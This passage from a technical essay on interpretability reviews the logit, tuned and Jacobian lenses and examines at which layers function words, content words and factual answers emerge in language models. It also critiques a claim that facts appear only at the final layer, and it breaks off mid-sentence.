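Both lenses pass the vector through the model's final normalization, which can change probabilities for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Some coordinates of the residual stream vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two such outliers that first appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation there. Because normalization divides the whole vector by its standard deviation, a large outlier shrinks the effect of every other coordinate. Suppose *Paris* leads its only rival by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.98. If an outlier that favors neither token makes the standard deviation four times as large, the lead falls to 1 logit and the probability to 0.73. If a later layer removes the outlier, the probability returns to 0.98 without any new information about France.

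GPT-2's normalization also has a learned offset, which adds a fixed amount to each token's logit at every layer. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, found a correlation of 0.656 between these amounts and the logarithm of token frequency. At layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, the token that the model would finally choose had a median rank of 43 under the logit lens. Without the offset, its median rank was 910. Much of a lens's early success can therefore come from a fixed preference for common tokens, even when the lens itself has no training.

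The last layer also changes token probabilities. Balogh compared the probability of the real next token just before and just after the final feedforward network in GPT-2 Small. He grouped positions by how many of seven particular neurons were active. More of these neurons are active in ordinary, predictable text. At positions where all seven were active, mostly at punctuation and function words, the network lowered the probability by 2 percentage points on average. At positions where none were active, it raised the probability by almost 19 points, though this group had only 206 tokens.

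A plot would therefore show easy tokens dipping slightly at the last step while hard ones rise. The rise may not reflect late factual recall, because Balogh did not sort the positions by whether they require facts, and 27% of the hard group are paragraph breaks and fragments of rare words. Rank and probability can also move in opposite directions in the same layer. Averaged over all the groups, the final network lowered the probability of the real next token by about 1 point but made more predictions correct. Among the positions where all seven neurons were active, it moved the right token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times.

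### A lens built from derivatives

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third readout, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final vector would change if one slightly changed each number in the vector at layer l. They computed these tables for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

The average runs over all passages, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. The resulting matrix takes the place of the tuned lens's learned map:

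JacobianLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l h_l))

Because the average includes later positions, a token ranks high if the vector tends to make the model output it at the current position or a later one. The lens also has no training target, so it isn't optimized to predict the final answer.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts required the model to identify an unnamed planet, Mars, and give its color. As depth increased, the Jacobian lens showed *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The logit lens showed *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" in lower ones. The tuned lens ranked *red* first from 38% of the network's depth onward and never ranked *Mars* first. Gurnee and colleagues say the tuned lens skips ahead by inferring from early signals what kind of token is coming, then giving the most likely token of that kind. A factual answer can therefore appear later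 in a logit-lens trajectory than it does in the model, or earlier in a tuned-lens trajectory.

The Jacobian lens is a poor replacement for either lens for following the next token. It matched the model's next-token distribution worst of the three, and did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they designed it to show intermediate thoughts. In another test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence containing the word "crookedly" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through that word, the lens showed *orange* across a range of layers and switched to the ending "edly" only in the last few. That ending appears late with this lens even though it is a copied token, which is about as easy as a token can be.

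The blog post on GPT-2 found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token, at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This is expected given the results on Claude. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens one to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because it is designed to include later positions. The author built the lens from at most 150 passages, but Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as 10 were enough for it to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts. The reason isn't clear, since the two projects measured different things in very different models.

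Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when an average of derivatives should give a good readout. Let f(h) be the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions, as a function of the vector h at layer l. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, then

J_l = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

which is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. Real vectors aren't exactly Gaussian, and the rest of the network isn't linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both causes were largest in the early layers and shrank toward the output. The Jacobian lens is therefore least reliable in the same part of the network as the others, and Gurnee and colleagues also describe its readouts there as noisy.

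Other researchers have already modified it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the R-lens of Blank and colleagues, which changes the rules for computing the derivatives but not the model's own calculation.

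The choice of lens matters more for some measurements than for others. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) measured how strongly certain signals register in each lens, which it calls loudness. In GPT-OSS-20B, loudness under the logit lens peaked at layer 13 and declined earlier than under the Jacobian lens. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, loudness under the logit lens was flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so its peak layer was not meaningful. By contrast, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can explain closed ones, found no significant change in its results when it replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens. This was an exploratory check on 100 yes-or-no prompts with a single random seed.

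### Decodable and used

A readout shows what a lens can decode from a layer. The model may not use that information, or may use it differently. For example, the tuned lens decodes *red* early, but it may have learned that vectors associated with Mars tend to precede *red*, while the model still has to get from Mars to *red* in later layers.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether their tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They found the directions that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, erased them from the model's vectors one at a time, and measured how much the output changed. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But erasing directions that hardly affected the lens still changed the model's output, so the model was using information that the lens barely used. These averages over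 ordinary text don't show that the lens and the model use the same information to recall a particular fact.

The Jacobian lens did better on a similar test. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts with a known intermediate step, such as "Mars", and erased the direction that each lens associates with that word. On prompts that required multi-step reasoning, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as erasing the tuned lens's or the logit lens's. The Jacobian lens therefore best identified what the model was computing with, even though another lens better predicts the next token.

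A model can also use information that every linear lens misses. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that an attention head's output may point toward the answer only after a later feedforward network transforms it. No fixed matrix and constant can reproduce that transformation, so the head scores low under both the logit lens and the tuned lens even if the answer depends on it.

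Pettyjohn and colleagues looked at the same gap in a much larger model, LLaMA-3.3-70B. They trained 482 lenses, covering the residual stream, attention and the feedforward networks at every layer. Intervening on the components where a behavior was easiest to see did not necessarily change it most.

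## Function words, content words and multi-token facts

Much of the evidence that factual tokens change late comes from single answers, where one name or date is taken to represent all the others. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, first released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, measured far more positions. It compared word classes in Wikipedia text, and the successive tokens of factual answers, in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and in Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B (32 layers each).

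### When each kind of token first leads

To compare word classes, the researchers gave each model up to 100,000 Wikipedia passages per class, cut off at random points, and had it predict the next word. The tagging program spaCy labeled the predicted word as a determiner (*the*, *a*), an adposition (*of*, *in*), punctuation, an adjective, a verb or a noun. The researchers then recorded the earliest layer at which that token ranked first under the tuned lens. Labeling the model's own prediction avoids the labeling errors in DoLa's count over news sentences.

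For facts, they used MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts built for testing edits to a model's knowledge. A prompt such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" calls for *New York City*. They grouped the facts by whether the answer had one, two or three tokens, and kept only the cases that the model got right. These are the approximate average layers at which each kind of token first ranked first:

| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
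|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 5 | 5 |
| Adjective, verb or noun | 20 | 20 |
| One-token fact | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | 25 | 25 |

Facts clearly arrive later than determiners such as *the*, but one-token facts don't arrive later than ordinary content words such as nouns and verbs. They arrive at about the same layer as content words in Llama 3 and about five layers earlier in Pythia. This comparison is rough because a MQuAKE prompt asks for one specific thing, while a Wikipedia passage cut at random may allow many continuations, and because the facts include only correct answers.

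The six word classes also leave out names and figures, the tokens that started the debate, unless the researchers merged them into the nouns. In its standard scheme, spaCy labels names such as *Soyinka* as proper nouns and figures such as *1986* as numerals, and neither class is among the six. The gap between layer 5 and layer 20 is between function words and content words, and most nouns and verbs in running text don't require a particular piece of knowledge.

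### The later tokens of an answer

In a multi-token answer, later tokens reach first place at earlier layers. For three-token facts in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached first place at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The third token of a correct factual answer therefore ranks first at a much earlier layer than the average noun or verb. *City* is part of a fact about the Statue of Liberty, but it is easy to guess after *New York*, just as *Bell* was easy after *Alexander Graham* in Yu and colleagues' heat map.

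The number of prompts behind each average supports this reading. Pythia-6.9B contributed 353 prompts for the first token of two-token facts and 2,085 for the second. The researchers apparently judged each position separately, with the correct earlier token already in the prompt, since the two numbers would match if they had required the whole answer to be right. If so, at least 1,732 of the second tokens come from facts whose first token the model got wrong. In those cases, the model couldn't produce the answer unaided but could complete it when given the first token. Most of the second tokens in the average are therefore easy tokens, even though they belong to facts. The averages for different positions also cover different sets of facts.

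The first token of an answer can also be easy to predict. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) points out that many universities have names that start with *University*, so a model learns to predict that word for many people. In the paper's data on where people studied, 29 of the 69 distinct universities have names that start with it. A model may therefore get the first token right without being able to identify the university.

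The first token of a long answer takes more layers than a one-token answer. The researchers suggest that this is because the model must also predict the tokens that complete the name. Word frequency may also contribute. Tokenizers give common strings their own token and split rarer ones, so one-token answers are probably more common words, which tend to rank first at earlier layers. Comparing short and long answers with equally common first tokens would help separate these explanations.

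Wrong answers count against the first explanation. The researchers left them out of the main results because a wrong answer has no fixed length and may not state a fact. For example, a model might continue "The capital of USA is" with "the best city in the world". For an appendix, they had Gemini 2.5, a Google model, pick out the wrong answers that did name something and mark where each name ended. The second token of a two-token name still appeared at an earlier layer than the first, as did the third token of a three-token name. But unlike longer correct answers, longer wrong answers didn't need more layers than one-token ones. A wrong three-token name has as many tokens to anticipate as a correct one, so length alone can't explain the extra layers that longer correct answers need. The researchers suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort.

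### Early guesses

Determiners may reach first place early because common words lead the tuned lens's first readouts by default, perhaps partly as a result of the lens's training. The researchers treat these words as guesses made before attention has gathered enough context. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80% of the first-layer guesses from the ten most frequent tokens differed from the final prediction, as did nearly all of those from outside the hundred most frequent tokens.

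These figures give a rough estimate of how many function words are early by default. One of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in at least 75% of layer-1 readouts, and about 20% of those guesses matched the final prediction, or about 15% of all positions. The same ten tokens were the final prediction at about 33% of positions. So when Pythia-6.9B's final prediction was one of these tokens, that token had already ranked first at layer 1 about 45% of the time (0.15/0.33).

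The first layer probably makes some use of the current token when guessing the next one. A fixed guess would match the final prediction 20% of the time only if that one token made up a fifth of all predictions, which is unlikely because the ten tokens together make up only a third. Using the current token would help, since *the* is a much better guess after *of* than after *the*.

Defaults at layer 1 also can't explain the whole gap between word classes. If 45% of determiners ranked first at layer 1 and the average for all determiners is layer 5, the other determiners averaged about layer 8, still far earlier than layer 20 for content words. This is only an estimate, because the ten most frequent tokens are not all determiners and a token can also rank first by default at layer 2 or 3.

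An answer can lead by default in the same way. When Pythia-6.9B had to label texts as *positive* or *negative*, *positive* ranked ahead on average until the last layer. Measuring difficulty by first-crossing layer would make *positive* look like the easier answer, although both words are the same kind of token at the same position.

### Taking the lead and keeping it

The first-crossing layer counts a token as early even if it leads once by default, drops back and returns much later. The settling layer, where a token crosses the rank threshold for the last time, avoids this error. When the researchers measured it, function words and punctuation still came before content words, and the pattern for facts was also similar. But the settling layer removes only part of the problem, because a default that no later layer displaces still counts as settled from the start.

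The two measures often differ. In Balogh's data on GPT-2 Small, the true next token ranked first in at least one tuned-lens readout at 47% of positions, but it was the final prediction at only 39%. About one in six of the true tokens that ranked first in some readout no longer did at the output.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also reports match rates, or how often the top token at a given layer is the same as the model's final output. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word. In Pythia-6.9B, the last token of a two- or three-token fact had a much higher match rate in early layers than the first token. The researchers present these rates as a test of early exit, which saves computation by stopping at a middle layer and outputting its top token.

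The match rates add little as a check on the crossing layers, because they come from the same tuned lens. They also start from the final token, which a system that stops early doesn't know. A lens that always ranked *the* first would have a perfect match rate wherever the final token was *the*. To decide whether to stop, a system needs the share of cases in which the token ranked first at an early layer is also the final token. For the most common tokens at layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, that share was only about 20%.

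Function words don't seem to settle early under every readout. They make up much of ordinary text, yet studies that use the model's own output matrix don't find that most tokens settle early. In *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024) looked for the earliest layer whose top token matched the final one in Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. The average was 20.7 for answering questions about stories, 21.1 for summarizing news and 23.5 for translation. These averages cover every token the model wrote, including the easy ones, yet they are about as late as the tuned lens's figure for content words.

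Settling layers come even later. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured them with the logit lens in six open models as they continued nine prompts about films, machine learning and metallic glasses. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and exceeded half in every model except Llama. Late settling is therefore common for tokens in general, at least under the logit lens, so it is weak evidence that a token states a fact.

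Llama-3.1-8B was the only one of the six models without further training after pretraining. Hu connects its low share with *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026), which found that such training and newer model designs tend to leave less room for early exit. But Llama also repeated itself, using only 45 different tokens in one run of 2,048. Repeated text is highly predictable, so the low share may partly reflect what Llama wrote. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* also found that early-exit patterns depended mostly on the model and only weakly on the task, so a layer number from Pythia-6.9B may not apply to another model.

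The layer at which a token settles also depends on its final rank. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea of settling from the top token to lower-ranked ones. The second-ranked token settles at the layer after which the token in second place stays the same, and the same definition applies to lower ranks. On 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT-2 XL, the top-ranked token tended to settle first, then the second, then the third. A GPT-2 XL with random weights, which has learned no facts, showed the same order down to fourth place.

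When two candidate tokens compete for one position, the token the model finally ranks second tends to settle later because it is second. If the model ranks *Seattle* first and *Olympia* second, for example, *Olympia* will tend to settle later, regardless of which city is the capital.

### Facts or hard predictions

As with DoLa's count over news sentences, factual tokens could rise late only because they are hard to predict. Individual cases in which a factual token is easy, or a non-factual one is hard, help to separate the effect of factuality from that of difficulty.

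In Balogh's examples from GPT-2 Small, *Lincoln* led from layer 0, while *second* took the lead only at layer 11, the last layer. *Lincoln* is a name, and DoLa's count over news text would have included it as an entity. But "Abraham" is enough to predict it, and the last feedforward network even slightly lowered its probability. The words just before *second*, "km per", presumably favor *hour*, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence about the speed of light to predict *second* instead. In a third prompt, about the 1969 landing, *moon* overtook *planet* at layer 10.

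These results come from three prompts in a small model. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that the logit-lens probabilities of likely next words fluctuated widely across layers, with very different patterns in the three models it examined, so the probabilities of *moon* or *second* might well stabilize at a different relative depth in another model.

The same token can also change from hard to easy within one response. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, made a heat map like DoLa's for GPT-OSS-120B, a 36-layer model, as it answered a graduate-level science question. The JSD from the final output became small at fairly shallow layers for function words and for stock phrases of the answer format. It stayed high until deep layers for tokens after a plus or equals sign and for the answer, *13*. After *13* had appeared once, its later occurrences converged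 at progressively earlier layers. The number was still just as factual, but the model could now copy it. This evidence comes from one response, and the readout formula omits the final normalization, but comparing occurrences of the same token is cleaner than comparing *13* with *and*.

Chen and colleagues interpret late convergence as a sign of effort in reasoning. They count a token as "deep-thinking" if its JSD first falls to 0.5 or below in roughly the last 15% of layers, though the JSD may rise again afterward. They describe this as a strict measure of settling because it uses the smallest JSD up to each layer, but that minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the JSD itself. Responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were usually more accurate on mathematics and science questions, with an average correlation of 0.69 over 32 combinations of model and test. Each correlation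 was calculated from only five groups of responses. Because it concerns whole responses, it doesn't show that the late tokens are the correct ones.

The largest test that takes difficulty into account comes from research on human reading. People read unpredictable words more slowly, and researchers usually measure unpredictability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, asked whether the depth at which a model's surprisal changes also matters. With the tuned lens, they read the surprisal s_i of the word that actually came next after each layer i of a model with L layers. They defined its resolution depth as the average position of the changes, weighted by their size:

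D = Σ_i v_i |s_i − s_{i−1}| / Σ_i |s_i − s_{i−1}|, with v_i = (i − ½)/L

Resolution depth is near 0 if the surprisal changes mostly in the first layers and near 1 if it changes mostly in the last ones. For example, in a model with four layers, the surprisal of one word might go from 10 to 4, 3, 3 and 3 nats, and that of another from 10 to 10, 9, 5 and 3. Both words change by 7 nats in total and end with a probability of about 0.05, but their resolution depths are 0.16 and 0.66.

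Riccio and Maturo computed resolution depth with ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models for 81,957 words from eight sets of English reading data. Six sets came from eye tracking, and in the other two, people read one word at a time at their own pace. Their statistical model of reading time already included each word's length, frequency, final surprisal and predictability from the previous word. It also included the entropy of the final output, the amount of change across layers and the surprisal from the best single middle layer. Adding resolution depth still improved its predictions on text that was not used to fit it. People spent longer on words that the language models resolved late and on the words right after them.

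The improvement is small, at 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word, or about 2% of what final surprisal contributes. For GPT-2 models on newspaper articles, a word whose resolution depth was one standard deviation higher took 0.6% to 1.3% longer to read. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the layers, and untrained networks didn't produce it. GPT-2's gain came almost entirely from one dataset and Pythia's from another. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a random sample, the average gain was 0.07 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reading data are modest evidence that depth carries information beyond a word's final surprisal.

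The resolution depths matter more than the reading times for comparing factual and easy tokens. In 79 of the 80 model-dataset combinations, words with higher final surprisal tended to resolve later. Any group of hard words would therefore tend to resolve later than function words, whether or not the hard words stated facts.

To remove this effect, Riccio and Maturo sorted the words into ten groups by final surprisal and, within each group, compared the fifth that resolved latest with the fifth that resolved earliest. The usual order then reversed slightly. The late words were more often function words in 60 of the 80 combinations, and the median share of function words was 55% among late words and 50% among early ones. The late words were also shorter in 74 combinations and more frequent in 65. In the newspaper articles, the most common late words under GPT-2 XL included *and*, *in*, *a*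 and *the*, and the most common early ones included *the*, *have* and *is*. *The* is in both lists, so the depth at which a word resolves depends on where it occurs as well as on which word it is. In a similar example from Lioubashevski and colleagues, GPT-2 XL predicted *artist* at two places in one text, and the prediction settled at layer 25 in one and layer 40 in the other.

The reversal partly depends on the measure. Resolution depth divides by the total change, and a frequent word may need little change to reach its final surprisal, so a small adjustment near the top of the network can give it a high resolution depth. However, in the average trajectories that Riccio and Maturo plotted for GPT-2 XL, late-resolved words keep a high surprisal through more of the network, which is more than a small adjustment. The result also relies on the tuned lens, and Riccio and Maturo note that its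 developers now describe the released versions as severely undertrained.

On this measure, few words of any kind had leveled off by the middle layers. Depending on the model, 60% to 89% of words did not reach 90% of their total change in surprisal until the top fifth of the layers. Many of these late changes may be too small to see on a plot of probability.

Riccio and Maturo suggest that a word resolves late when the nearby words don't determine it but the wider context does. This would fit the examples from GPT-2 Small, where "Abraham" is enough to predict *Lincoln* but predicting *second* depends on words further back. On this account, a name can resolve early and a preposition late. Their comparison separates function words from all other words but does not single out names and dates, so it doesn't show whether a fact takes more layers than an ordinary noun that is equally hard to predict.

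## Answers that appear only at the last layer

In most of the curves so far, factual tokens rise over several upper layers. Gao (2026) claims in *MechLens* that most facts instead stay invisible to the logit lens until the last layer and then appear abruptly, a pattern Gao calls late crystallization. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, 85.9% of correct answers reportedly never entered the top ten tokens at any middle layer. Gao's measure doesn't check whether Qwen went on to give those answers, so this figure alone doesn't show that the model recalls them late.

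### A default value for missing answers

Gao used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. For each one, Gao read every layer with the logit lens and recorded the first-crossing layer of a, the first token of the correct answer, with the top ten as the threshold:

first-crossing layer = the smallest l for which rank_l(a) ≤ 10

If the token *a* never enters the top ten at a middle layer, Gao sets the value to the last layer, even if *a* isn't in the top ten there either. In Gao's table for Qwen2.5-7B, 702 of the 817 questions fall in the row for layer 28, which Gao labels "final / never".

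Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each of those answers enters the top ten only at the last layer. Another model gets those same 80 questions wrong and ranks the first tokens of the correct answers in the thousands even at the output. Both models would score 80%.

Balogh counted the two cases separately for GPT-2 Small, using the tuned lens and first place as the threshold. The true next token ranked first only at the last layer at 3.0% of positions, and never ranked first at 53.0%. Gao's rule would have labeled all 56% "late", although the model never ranked about 95% of those tokens first. Balogh's tokens come from ordinary Wikipedia text, so the proportion for Qwen could be quite different, but Gao's figures are consistent with any number from 0 to 702 answers that appear only at the last layer.

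The table below lists Gao's results. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the average layer at which answers first entered the top ten, counting only those that did so before the last layer.

| Model | Layers | Last layer or never | Average, all answers | Average, earlier answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 30.8 | 14 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | 27.4 | 22 |
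| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | 27.3 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | 46.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | 29.4 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | 26.3 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 37.3% | 25.5 | 24 |

Gao reports that facts emerge beyond 80% of the network's depth in every model. The default value accounts for much of this late emergence. In Pythia-6.9B, the few answers that appeared before the last layer emerged at about layer 14 of 32 on average, or 43% of the depth.

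Gao links the differences between models to their attention mechanisms, since Mistral's layers attend only to a sliding window of recent text, but acknowledges that this is untested. Another possible explanation is instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned Qwen has the same architecture as the base model but less than half its share of answers that appear only at the last layer. The answers that appear earlier do so at about the same depth in both. Instruction tuning may have made more facts visible in the middle layers, or it may just have taught Qwen to answer questions directly, which would put more of the tracked tokens among its likely first words.

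### How TruthfulQA answers begin

TruthfulQA is a poor source of facts that a model can be expected to state. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built it from questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tested candidate questions on GPT-3, threw out those it consistently answered correctly and kept 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. They say they designed the questions so that ordinary language-model training does not reward the correct answers. Many of those answers should therefore rank low at the output.

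The base models' multiple-choice scores support the same conclusion. Without intervention, Llama, Mistral and Qwen scored between 19% and 22% on MC1. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a later post by the test's creators, MC1 pairs one correct answer with four or five wrong ones, so random guessing would score about the same.

The first token of a correct answer often doesn't state the fact either. Lin and colleagues give correct answers to eight example questions. Only the answer about who caused the 9/11 attacks starts with a name. The others start with *No*, *Nothing*, *Your*, *Most*, *The*, *There* and *You*. A model's correct answer that cracking one's knuckles is harmless might start with *Cracking*, but the reference answer starts with *Nothing*, so the measure could count this fact as late.

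A larger sample looks much the same. Among 20 entries in *truthful qa formatted*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, three correct answers start with a name that answers the question, such as *Nauru* for the smallest country of at least one square mile. Six start with *No* or *Nothing*, eight repeat words from the question, and three decline to answer or point out that people disagree. For a question about what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012, the correct answer and all eight wrong ones start with *CERN*, so the rank of that token can't show whether the model is about to give the correct answer, which names the Higgs boson, or a wrong one.

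Gao treats the first token's layer as a lower bound, because the rest of the answer might emerge at deeper layers. In a check on 100 questions, the average first-crossing layer of the later tokens differed from that of the first by less than half a layer. This is hard to reconcile with *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, where the second and third tokens of correct answers became the top prediction many layers before the first token did. The default value would produce a difference close to zero if most tokens at every position received it.

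Gao also tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 exam questions from MMLU, and 98.2% of the correct answers appeared only at the last layer or not at all. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* gave Pythia-6.9B four solved examples before each MMLU question and found that the four option letters reached the top ranks of the tuned lens by about the middle of the network, before the model had selected one. With such a prompt, the correct letter would enter the top ten early whether or not the model could answer the question. Gao's 98.2% suggests that Qwen wasn't about to answer with a letter, or that Gao tracked the wording of the options instead of their letters.

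### Gao's supporting evidence

Gao anticipates the objection that the logit lens might miss information in the middle layers. A tuned lens trained on 2,000 Wikipedia passages gave a last-layer share of 85.7%, almost the same as the logit lens's 85.9%. But the two lenses gave the same first-crossing layer for only 74.9% of the questions. At most 74.9% of questions were therefore last-layer under both lenses, so at least 11.0% were last-layer only under the logit lens and at least 10.8% only under the tuned lens. The lenses disagreed on whether the answer first appeared at the last layer for at least 21.8% of the questions, but the totals are similar because the disagreements nearly cancel out.

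The tuned lens also had a lower average, 25.1 against 27.3. The answers it placed before the last layer therefore appeared at about layer 8 on average, compared with layer 23 under the logit lens. Words such as *The* and *No* could produce this gap, since the tuned lens tends to rank common tokens highly in early layers. A better lens wouldn't resolve the objection about missing answers. If a token is outside the top ten at the output, training a lens to match the output doesn't push that token into the top ten at earlier layers.

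Raising the threshold from the top ten tokens to the top 100 doesn't answer the objection either. 64.7% of Qwen's answers still reached the top 100 only at the last layer or not at all. Gao takes this as a sign that the finding is robust, but a token the model was never likely to output would also miss the top 100.

At Gao's strictest threshold, which required the tracked token to rank first, the share was 100%, so the token didn't lead at any middle layer for any of the 817 questions. In Balogh's data, the logit lens was already almost as accurate one layer before the end as at the output. Unless Qwen's last layer rearranges the ranking far more drastically, Qwen probably rarely put the tracked token first even at the output. Gao's token lookup could also contribute to the 100%, because tokenizers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and Gao doesn't specify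 which one the analysis follows.

Gao's main evidence that the pattern is specific to facts is a comparison with sentiment classification, in which a model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each cell gives the share of correct answers that appeared only at the last layer or never appeared.

| Model | Sentiment | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 84.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% | 26.8% |
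| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 70.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 100% | 89.8% |

Gao excludes Pythia and Gemma from the comparison because they can't do the task without examples, and explains that their 100% scores don't reflect information that emerges late. This is sensible, but it also implies that the measure gives the maximum score to a model that can't do the task at all. Gao doesn't similarly exclude factual questions that a model can't answer.

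Qwen's 0.5% shows that the measure can detect tokens before the last layer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because the two tasks also differ in the number of possible answers. Sentiment has only two labels, so both can easily fit in the top ten. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Pythia-6.9B, given four examples, moved both sentiment labels into the top ranks well before it selected one. Llama's 49.5% may have a similar cause. If one label entered the top ten early and the other didn't, about half of the correct answers would count as late. A fairer control would use open-ended questions that don't depend on facts, or factual questions with two possible answers.

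Gao says the TruthfulQA column covers 200 questions, but none of its five percentages is a multiple of 0.5%, as any share of 200 must be.

Gao also found that the average first-crossing layer in Qwen2.5-7B differed between TruthfulQA's categories. It was 22.1 for logical falsehoods and exactly 28.0, with no variation, for history, psychology and weather. Gao concludes that a model can compute some answers in the middle layers but recalls memorized ones only at the end. But some of the logical questions, such as whether a dog is always a dog, have answers that start with *Yes* or *No*. Both words are likely ways to begin an answer to any yes-or-no question, so the format may explain the earlier average. A default value would also produce an average of exactly 28.0 with no variation.

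Gao ran two more experiments to find the cause. Removing the final normalization from Qwen2.5-7B left the last-layer share at 85.9%, and Gao infers that the pattern lies in the residual stream. But normalization in Qwen mainly divides the vector by a single number, which can't change the order of the tokens. Multiplying the normalized vector by a constant can't change the order either, yet Gao reports that multiplying by 1.2 raised the share to 87.6% and multiplying by 1.5 raised it to 95.7%, so the code must have changed something besides the scale.

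In the other experiment, Gao removed attention heads one at a time at the layer where each answer supposedly emerged. In all five base models, which came from different families, no head affected the answer's rank much more than the rest. Gao takes this to mean that recall is spread across the network. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a few heads stood out on multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly. A model that was never going to give the tracked answer may have no head that contributes much to it.

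### DoLa and steering

Gao argues that a model's last-layer share predicts whether DoLa or contrastive activation addition (CAA) will make it more truthful. CAA computes a direction from pairs of truthful and untruthful prompts and adds it to the residual stream while the model runs. The table shows MC1 scores, with the relative change in brackets.

| Model | Last layer or never | Unmodified | DoLa | CAA |
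|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 20.4% | 22.8% (+11.4%) | 27.1% (+32.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 19.0% | 19.3% (+1.9%) | 25.3% (+33.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 22.2% | 27.8% (+25.4%) | 25.6% (+15.5%) |

DoLa gained 5.6 percentage points on Qwen and 0.4 on Llama (three of 817 questions). Gao proposes that DoLa works better when the last-layer share is above about 80%, and CAA when it is below. Only one of the three models is above that threshold, and on that model DoLa's lead over CAA was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

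Gao also describes the relationship as monotonic, but DoLa's relative gain did not improve steadily against CAA's as the share rose. In order of rising share, it was 20.9 points lower than CAA's on Mistral, 31.6 lower on Llama and 9.9 higher on Qwen. The CAA scores may also be too high. Gao computed the directions from 256 TruthfulQA "training pairs" and tested on all 817 questions, but Lin and colleagues provided only those 817 questions, as a test set. Unless Gao wrote new pairs, the two sets overlap.

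Even a reliable gain from DoLa wouldn't show that facts arrive at the last layer. On Qwen, DoLa nearly always chose layer 0 or 1 for its contrast, so any token whose probability rose after that layer would benefit. The chosen layer also had almost no correlation with the first-crossing layer (r = −0.057). The gain may not come from facts, either. After restoring the missing softmax, Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa did nothing for Mistral 7B and lowered the MC1 score of Qwen 2 7B. Gao reports DoLa scores without saying whether they include the softmax.

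Gao then built CrystalBoost on the theory. It suppresses directions associated with surface patterns in the first half of the layers and amplifies factual directions in roughly the last fifth. It raised MC1 by 8.4% in relative terms on Llama but by only 2.2% on Qwen, where most of the facts were supposed to emerge late. Gao explains that CrystalBoost acts on the residual stream, where the facts are still implicit, whereas DoLa acts on the logits. With that explanation, the theory is consistent with either result.

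### Keeping only the answers a model gives

A straightforward test would let the model answer each question and keep only the correct answers. It would then follow the token that actually states the fact, such as *Higgs* in a sentence about CERN, with the model's own preceding words in the prompt. The share of late arrivals would be

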